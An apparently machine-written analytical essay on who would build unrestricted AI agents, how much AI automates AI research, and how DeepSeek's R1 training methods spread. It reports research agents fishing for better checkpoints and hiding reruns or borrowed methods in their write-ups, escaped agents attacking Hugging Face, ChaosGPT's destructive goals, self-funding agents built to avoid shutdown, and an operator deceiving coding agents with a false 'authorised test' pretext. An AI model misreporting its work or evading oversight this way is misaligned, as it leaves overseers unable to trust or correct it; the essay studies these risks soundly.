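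If all the leading laboratories stopped building agents, outsiders would lose some of this help, so they would probably progress more slowly than they do now. How much more slowly would depend on what they could do with open weights, published methods and their own research. If only one laboratory stopped, the others would continue to supply customers and imitators. Each laboratory therefore has some grounds for saying that its own restraint would achieve little, but this is not evidence that joint restraint would fail.

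## Who would build unrestricted autonomous agents, and why?

If every leading laboratory stopped building agents, the outcome would depend on who else wanted to build them and what kind they wanted. Companies, criminals, governments, hobbyists and researchers already build agents. Very few of them seem to want an agent that nobody controls, and those few have little money and no large models of their own.

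### What "unrestricted" can mean

An agent can lack restrictions in three ways, and the online shop with the double-charging bug shows how they differ.

- **No content safeguards.** The model does not refuse harmful requests. If its user asks it to break into a rival's shop, it tries.
- **No human approval.** The agent acts without waiting for a person to agree to each step. It rewrites the payment code and puts the new version live while the programmer is asleep.
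- **An open-ended goal.** Nothing counts as finishing the job. The owner tells the agent to make as much money as possible and leaves it to decide how, for as long as it runs.

A system can have any one of these features without the others. Claude Code's new default removes most approvals, but the model still refuses some requests, and it stops once it has fixed the bug it was given. A chatbot that will answer any question has no safeguards, but it can't act on its own. Crime mostly requires an agent without safeguards, and removing approvals makes the crime less work. The fear that people could permanently lose control of AI is mainly about agents that pursue open-ended goals without approval.

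Models without safeguards may also be less independent than their sellers suggest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described underground AI services that criminals advertised as independent but that ran on commercial models. The owners of those models could cut off the services' access.

### Companies

Companies have by far the most chips, money and skilled staff. They gain speed by removing approval steps, but they gain much less from removing content safeguards, which protect them from lawsuits and scandals. Few customers want an agent with an open-ended goal, since they usually have a particular job in mind.

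Competition can quickly change a company's position. In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the free personal agent OpenClaw to a virus. By May, Microsoft was internally testing a product based on OpenClaw.

Some developers also compete by offering control over agents. OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw* describes a free package for running agents under rules that limit their actions, and lists it as an alternative to commercial agents such as OpenAI's Dots. Companies are probably the easiest group to deter, because they have known addresses, assets courts can seize and customers who can leave. But a company that keeps asking for approval after its rivals have stopped may lose customers to them.

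### Criminals

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, with no human involvement. The attackers' system, which the analysts named "exploit_agent", linked several AI agents to a mix of frontier models and models that the attackers hosted themselves. The agents watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out what weakness each fix repaired, wrote an attack and launched it.

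Otto reports that the code had comments in Russian and that data on the attackers' server suggested they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Investigators also found programs for exploring a system after a break-in, including one that deleted rival attackers' tools. The attacks were fast but left obvious traces. Google did not name a group or state, so the attackers may not have been ordinary criminals.

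Google has identified a case in which language models found a weakness, wrote the attack and used it to gain access. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, told Information Age that it was the first such case the company had identified (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). Google had previously seen attackers use AI for parts of this work.

People still set the system up. One of the Russian comments included instructions on where to enter the keys that give access to AI models, and somebody presumably chose the French sites. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, describes limited human involvement. The attackers had removed approvals and apparently got around content safeguards, but they had given the system a fairly narrow job. This case is good evidence that people will build agents to commit crimes without supervision,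 but it does not show that they want agents to choose their own aims.

Other attackers have done much the same with ready-made products. CloudSEK, a security company, found an operator running several commercial and open-source coding agents with every approval step switched off. The operator supervised them through Telegram and falsely told the agents they were doing an authorised security test. The operator's files contained more than 12,000 records of administrator accounts that the attack had secretly created on other people's websites.

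Criminals steal some of the resources they need. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and tried to get more graphics chips. Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developers' credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Criminals would be unlikely to pay so much if free downloadable models were just as useful to them, so the owners of closed models probably still control something criminals need.

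One person can run many attacks at once if their agents don't need approval to act. CyberInsider reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI makes work cheaper for small criminal groups that might once have needed a specialist.

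The threat of arrest does little to deter criminals the police cannot identify or reach. Cutting off their access is more practical, and Google says it disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts. Criminals also have a financial reason to keep control of their agents, because an agent that ignores its targets or attracts attention costs them money.

### States

States can command more resources than any criminal group, and some can order companies to help them. Costello thinks government-backed hackers still have an edge in sophisticated, long-running operations.

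The published cases mostly concern espionage. Otto reports that a group linked to China was building an automated attack system, probably for spying. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent alongside DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Their link to China is only suspected. Investigators found the campaign by following traces of malware that other researchers had tentatively connected to China.

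Spies, like criminals, gain speed and scale when their AI agents can act without human approval. Armed forces also need drones that can keep operating after losing their radio link, when they cannot receive approval. Neither use requires an open-ended goal. A government that builds a weapon generally wants it to attack the chosen target and then stop.

China's treatment of OpenClaw shows that a state can want both more agents and more control over them. In March 2026 the authorities restricted its use in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Local governments in several technology centres still announced support for businesses built around it.

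Domestic law does little to stop a state from building AI agents for its spies. The state might hold back if it feared retaliation or believed the AI agents could be unreliable.

### Hobbyists and open-source developers

Hobbyists were removing approval steps from AI agents before the leading companies sold any. In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, released AutoGPT, a free program that broke a goal into smaller tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to work through them. Within about a week, someone had used it to make ChaosGPT.

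ChaosGPT's user gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The user also turned on "continuous mode", which let it run without approvals. According to The Quint, a warning first appeared that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons. According to Vice, it found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and concluded that this was the most powerful weapon ever detonated. It then posted about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers. It also tried to recruit other AI agents, but BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* says the safeguards in OpenAI's models stopped them from helping.

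The episode was harmless because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same task, and its user had to pay OpenAI for every step. The user may well have been joking, but running such an agent as a joke is safe only if the agent is incompetent, and agents are now much more competent.

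OpenClaw brought personal agents to far more people. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and works with a model the user chooses, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star works roughly like a bookmark, and other programmers had made 47,700 copies of the code to modify.

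Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation was set up to look after the project. Companies including Tencent announced services based on OpenClaw, and programmers wrote alternatives. One, NanoClaw, isolates the agent more strictly from the rest of the user's computer. OpenAlternative's *Hermes Agent* describes a rival from the company Nous Research that has about 240,000 stars.

These developers need only a computer, a free scaffold and access to someone else's model. They remove limits mainly for convenience, because an agent is more useful if it can read email, change calendars and run commands without asking each time. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, was easier to install but still left its sandbox off by default.

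The cost of model calls and the fear of losing data deter some hobbyists. Safer default settings might achieve more, since many people probably never change them.

A few hobbyists want to see what agents do without human control. After one of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a GitHub user called thooton published a program that invited people to "Spawn your Rogue Agent today!" Its stated purpose was to find out whether agents could escape human oversight and destroy humanity.

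Open-source developers also supply tools to people whose motives they do not share, so a hobbyist who only wants help with email can improve the tools available to a criminal. The criminal operator that CloudSEK found used Hermes Agent among other programs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker using Hermes Agent with DeepSeek. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) that attackers were adopting agent frameworks made for security testing.

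### People who want AI to be independent

Some people think an agent should not need an owner. *Automaton*, a free project from Conway Research, appeared in early 2026. Its creator, who uses the name Sigil, complains that people have built minds that can think for themselves but have not let them act independently. Each copy creates its own cryptocurrency wallet, tries to earn money to pay for the computer it runs on, and is designed to shut down if it cannot pay.

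The Automaton project has a written constitution, but BestHub's *Automaton* calls it a social contract rather than a technical guarantee. COAI Research's critical analysis, *Position*, links the project to the risk that people will gradually lose power to AI systems.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar case in more academic language. It proposes that agents should become economic peers of humans, with property and identities that do not depend on any human operator.

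Ideological and commercial motives overlap. Sigil also runs a cloud computing service, and EigenCloud, which promotes independent agents in *From wallet to company*, has built one, a cartoonist called Sovra. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) gives making money as a reason people put agents on systems where nobody can recall them. Its main example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs, and create successor agents.

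These builders value the absence of an off switch, so warnings about losing control may not deter them. But they have limited resources, and their agents cost as much to run as anyone else's. Automaton had 4,524 stars about three months after it was created, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. OpenClaw, an assistant, had more than fifty times as many at about the same age. Stars measure interest rather than use, but the gap suggests that far more people want an assistant than an independent machine.

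### Researchers

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study what it would take for an agent to support and copy itself without human help. They say they do not advocate building one, but they expect that some people would build one for profit and that others might release one as an open-ended experiment.

Their first condition is that the agent's expected income must at least cover its costs:

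E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's average income over a period, and C is what it spends on model calls, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose the agent sells posters for $5, and each attempt to sell one costs $0.75. It breaks even if 15% of its attempts end in a sale. At 10%, it loses $0.25 per attempt on average and eventually runs out of money.

The second condition is that new copies start faster than people shut them down, because even an agent that earns enough to cover its costs runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. If the copies together start two new ones a week and hosting companies remove three, the population shrinks, however profitable each copy is.

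Qu and colleagues think the necessary technologies already exist but have not been shown to work together over long periods. Websites ban automated accounts, people can trick agents into giving away money, and profitable work can disappear. But agents are getting better at paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that Qu and colleagues cite, the best agent produced professional-quality work 2.5% of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

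They also expect early builders to keep a share of the money, either through a wallet shared with the agents or a kind of tax. With a shared wallet, the builder could stop the agents by withdrawing the funds. The profit motive may therefore preserve some control, at least at first.

Researchers at the leading laboratories have far more resources, and they sometimes remove limits to measure what a model can do. OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Employers and ethics reviewers can restrain such work, but some of it is necessary, because nobody can measure a dangerous ability that a model's limits block.

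### If most builders want obedient agents

The table compares five systems.

| System | Content safeguards removed or evaded | Acts without approval | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default | No | Mostly | No |
| exploit_agent | Apparently | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw | Depends on the model | Often | Usually not |
| ChaosGPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automaton | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes |

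All five builders or users removed approvals, but only two gave their agents open-ended goals, and neither had frontier-scale resources. This supports one reply to the objection that others will build agents anyway, which is that plenty of people are willing to build agents, but most want the agents to obey them. Even the criminal with a fleet of coding agents kept supervising them. If the danger came only from people who deliberately release uncontrolled agents, there would be few willing builders.

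The reply is less comforting if builders cannot reliably make their agents obey. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and join websites for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible partners. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes attackers with a similar problem. One of their agents wrongly recorded that an attack method had worked, and others kept receiving tasks based on that claim even after more than 27 follow-up tests failed.

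Some invented numbers illustrate how much the reliability of control matters, assuming all the chances are independent. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run powerful agents that they want to control, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of seriously losing control. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 63%. Now suppose that five people want to release an uncontrolled agent, and each has a 10% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Making control ten times more reliable would cut the first figure to about 10% but leave the second unchanged.

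An accidental release should be easier to stop than a deliberate one because the owner wants to stop it, but the owner has to notice it first. OpenAI took eleven days to spot suspicious activity by its escaped agents. A smaller developer using a similarly capable model would probably have fewer people and tools to watch it, and could take longer.

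## How much AI research can AI now do for a small team?

Most people who want to build their own agents have far fewer staff than a leading laboratory. If AI systems could do the work of the missing staff, a weak developer might catch up without hiring anyone, which would greatly strengthen the objection that others will build agents anyway.

AI research involves at least three kinds of work. Engineering means writing the training code, running it and fixing it when it breaks. Experiments test whether an idea works, and they need chips. Judgement means choosing what to try and noticing when an approach has failed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a frontier company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Three categories are enough here because AI helps much more with engineering than with experiments or judgement.

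### Agents can do most of the engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, credits for renting graphics chips and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original paper's authors would then grade it.

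The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People had to repair one bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

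The start-up Mirendil has tried a much bigger project. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, one of its researchers used agents to pre-train a coding model from an empty code repository in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. Agents did more than 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting. On code from seven projects outside its training data, the model was second only to Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, at predicting what came next. The company reported these results itself and has not yet done the post-training that would make the model useful as an agent. Still, this kind of job has usually taken about a hundred specialists. A hobbyist could not afford $10 million, but a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

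### They are much worse at choosing what to try

The reviewers rejected both papers in the Kirgis study, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They knew an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. But the agents also had an automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance either.

Both agents started with ideas close to those in the original work, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not help and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". When the automated reviewer criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

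Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the companies have released stronger models since.

Epoch AI ran a quantitative test, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better post-training technique. It compared their results with SDPO, a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) that neither model had seen. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that fails to fix the double-charging bug learns only that it failed. SDPO also uses the error messages, which contain clues about what went wrong.

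GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. It also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by chance. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The agents in the Kirgis study did not cheat like this, possibly because they had no single score to push up. This kind of cheating hurts a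 small team more than a large one, because somebody competent has to check every result and a small team has fewer people who can.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Agents therefore still have some trouble getting a known idea to work.

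Models seem to do better on more routine work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on the group's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65%. The Decoder reports a much stronger claim from Anthropic, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction between major changes of approach. That could be true even if agents are bad at original research, because many decisions in a laboratory are about which setting to test next.

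Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising a known score. If it is mostly raising known scores, an agent with poor judgement can still help a small team a great deal.

### Research agents that outsiders can use or copy

Improving a known score is also the easiest part of research to automate. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the search continues from the best ones. Free programs now run similar loops. One of them, Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and measures whether the model improves.

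An independent project, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, trains an open 14-billion-parameter model to get better at Karpathy's task using SDPO, the method that Epoch AI's agents could not match. Epoch AI's test is harder than what most followers face, because they can read how a method works instead of having to reinvent it. Another programmer, Danau5tin, has published *ai-trains-ai*, which contains code for training an agent to train other agents.

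The most capable example is MLExpert, an agent for machine-learning engineering from East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and tested it on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. It did well enough for a medal in 37.9% of them. Training then had three stages:

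1. The model imitated general examples of coding and tool use. Its medal rate rose to 47.0%.
2. It imitated 636 records of stronger models working on machine-learning and scientific problems. The team cut off the end of a record if the stronger model had gone on to make its own solution worse. The medal rate rose to 62.1%.
3. It practised with reinforcement learning, getting a reward after each experiment instead of waiting for the end of a 12-hour task. A crash caused by the model scored −1, a bronze or silver medal about 1 and a gold about 2, with up to 0.2 added or taken away according to whether the result beat the previous one. The medal rate reached 72.7%.

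GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% with the same scaffold, a difference of one medal across 22 contests. MLExpert used a single H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, for each task, which many university groups could afford.

The MLExpert paper explains the training recipe in detail, and the starting model is open, so another team could attempt a copy. The paper does not state a licence or announce that anyone can download the trained model. Most of the practice problems came from old Kaggle contests, which AI agents had converted into tasks with hidden answers.

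Kaggle contests have clear scores and need little compute, so a medal is weak evidence that MLExpert could help build a frontier model. In a more relevant test, Du and colleagues had MLExpert, which costs little to run, improve another agent's scaffold without changing the weights of the small model that agent used. The agent's accuracy on competition mathematics problems from other years rose from 20.0% to 43.7%.

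### Faster labour does not make experiments faster

Suppose that a small team needs ten months to develop a training method, of which four go on labour and six on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the labour five times faster, the four months shrink to 0.8 and the whole project takes 6.8 months. It has sped up about 1.5 times. More generally, if labour takes up a share f of the time and becomes k times faster, the speed-up is:

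S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

| Labour's share of the time | Speed-up if labour is 5 times faster | Speed-up if labour takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |

A team with plenty of chips and few staff is near the bottom of the table and gains a lot from agents, while one that mostly waits for chips gains little, however good its agents become. The formula also assumes that agents choose experiments as well as people would. If poor choices added two months of wasted experiments to the ten-month project, the speed-up would fall from 1.5 to 1.1.

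Public demonstrations mostly avoid this problem by using tiny models. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* points out that an experiment on a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes minutes and costs almost nothing to repeat. A single trial of frontier post-training can take weeks. OpenRSI, a project building more realistic tests for research agents, lists three sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on one H100 chip. On eight H100s, the longest would take 109 days.

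The best results on small models are still impressive. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small model in fewer steps. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Kimi K3, which has open weights, closed 52%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 36%, so a team that relies on open weights already has a useful research assistant. But each run used eight H200 chips for up to eight days, and Prime Intellect is not convinced that tricks found this way would work for training real models.

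Small budgets buy more than they once did. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes a model, trained in 43 hours, that easily beats GPT-2 on a set of general language tests. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained a much smaller model from scratch on records of coding agents at work, and it solved 34 of 91 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Both models are far from the frontier, where the resources needed are growing. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training is quickly moving out of reach for outsiders, much as pre-training was at the start of 2023.

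### Does AI help narrow the gap or widen it?

A small team has good reason to expect more from AI than a leading laboratory does, because the laboratory already employs hundreds of skilled engineers, while the small team may have too few to start a project at all. Mirendil's model, for example, might not exist without agents. Public models' research abilities are also rising fast and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

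However, the leading companies have better models than the ones they sell, and far more chips. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

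METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could speed up other developers. The company evidently believes that outsiders lack some useful knowledge and could use it if they had it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times faster. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times more productive. Anthropic's staff informally report that their internal models make them about 12 times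 more productive.

In the same model, a small team whose labour became five times more productive would make discoveries about 2.2 times faster. This is higher than the 1.5 in the worked example because extra labour in this model partly makes up for missing experiments. But the team would need enough chips to run the agents as well as the experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

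On this evidence, the leaders probably gain more from AI, at least compared with teams that are short of chips. But a follower can fall further behind and still reach a dangerous level of ability sooner than it would have without AI. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind, and AI makes the leader 2 times faster and the follower 1.5 times faster. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 8 months instead of 12. By then, the leader has made another 16 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap has grown from 12 months to 16. If an agent at the leader's present level could already do serious harm, the follower's getting there four months sooner matters more than the wider gap.

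Small teams would still have this help if the leading laboratories kept their products tool-like. A chatbot that writes and debugs training code is a tool, and a small team could use it to build an agent. The team could no longer leave those laboratories' best models to work unattended for days unless it wrote its own code to run them in a loop. Otherwise, it could settle for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

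## How did the methods for training reasoning models and agents become public?

A small team that cannot invent a good training method can often use a published one. One of the most influential publications came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 it released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, along with a paper on how it was trained. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and kept most of its method secret, but DeepSeek's decision to publish was enough to give everyone a working method.

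### What DeepSeek published and what it kept back

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's base model and learned only through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without examples of good reasoning to copy. A program checked each maths answer against the known solution and ran tests on each piece of code. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

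R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek therefore used a longer process:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised with reinforcement learning, earning a small extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated a larger set of examples, which also covered writing and other everyday tasks.
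4. It went through a second round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

DeepSeek scored the reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that models learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes during long training.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper described the algorithm and the order of the training stages, but not everything another developer needed to copy the model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of replication attempts, that DeepSeek had not released its training data or the detailed configuration of each stage. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper with a long supplement that covered many of these settings. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that the company had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s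 AI models*).

The supplement also gave the cost of training R1, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek r1* estimates $5.3 million for the base model by multiplying 2.66 million chip-hours by $2 an hour. That calculation leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and some industry experts doubted DeepSeek's figures. But if they are roughly right, teaching the model to reason cost about a twentieth as much as building the base model.

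### How the algorithm works

DeepSeek trained both models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A rule scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group. This number is the answer's advantage.
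4. It adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. It moves on to new questions, using the updated model.

The formula for the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards each of the two correct answers and more weakly away from each of the six wrong ones.

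| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training adjusts the model strongly in response to a rare success or a rare failure. But if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Practice problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

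GRPO also has two ways of limiting how much the model changes. The first caps the change from a single update. With a typical cap of 20%, once an update has made a good answer 20% more likely, the algorithm stops rewarding any further increase. The second is a penalty that grows as the model becomes less like an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek set this penalty very low and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

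An older algorithm, PPO, does much the same job as GRPO but needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That prediction is difficult when the main model may change its approach halfway through. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reported that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on a set of maths problems. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory, computing and tuning, which matters most to teams with few chips.

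The algorithm is short enough for a student to write. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version from Fudan University with 300 lines of core code. Running it takes a lot of computation. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That makes about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of words long.

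### The rush to copy R1

Other groups began publishing copies within weeks, and some repeated the reinforcement learning. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, started with a base model of 3 billion parameters (weights) and cost less than $30 in computing. According to Ji and colleagues, the model learned to correct itself on arithmetic and logic puzzles. SimpleRL, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used 8,000 maths problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which beat similar models that had learned by imitation. Both projects used PPO, so the exact algorithm does not seem to have been essential.

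Other groups skipped reinforcement learning and trained models to imitate worked solutions, most of which came from R1. This is a form of distillation. The table gives results collected by Zhang and colleagues, with one of DeepSeek's small models for comparison. All the starting models belong to Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Instruct" means Alibaba had already trained the model to follow instructions.

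| Project | Starting model | Worked examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's small model | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | 57.1% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 | 36.7% |

DeepSeek's small model, with 7 billion parameters, had scored 55.5%. Light-R1, whose data was public, matched it with about a tenth of the examples. Open-R1 did less well. These scores are now far behind the frontier, but they show how quickly outsiders could reproduce part of a new ability once they had a description of the method and a model to learn from.

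### How much did the base model already contain?

LIMO's result on competition mathematics is surprising because the training set had only 817 examples. To select them, LIMO began with tens of millions of problems, used another model to remove the easy ones, and collected solutions from human experts and several strong models before choosing the best. Similarly, s1 reduced 59,000 questions to 1,000. Because 817 examples cannot contain much mathematics, the starting model must have already known most of what it needed. The examples probably taught it to work for longer and check its answers.

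Training on more examples still helped. Light-R1 started from the same model as LIMO and scored 16 points higher. Other differences in the data might account for part of that gap, but the gap is hard to explain if the examples only brought out an ability the model already had in full.

DeepSeek's base model, too, could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. It gained this ability from its pre-training data, which DeepSeek says in its supplement contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose.

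In an experiment that fits this account, Ji and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of three levels of difficulty. The model improved most from training on problems it could already solve some of the time. Very hard problems helped less, as expected, since the algorithm learns nothing when every answer is wrong. The published method is therefore worth much more to a team that also has a good base model.

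### From answers to actions

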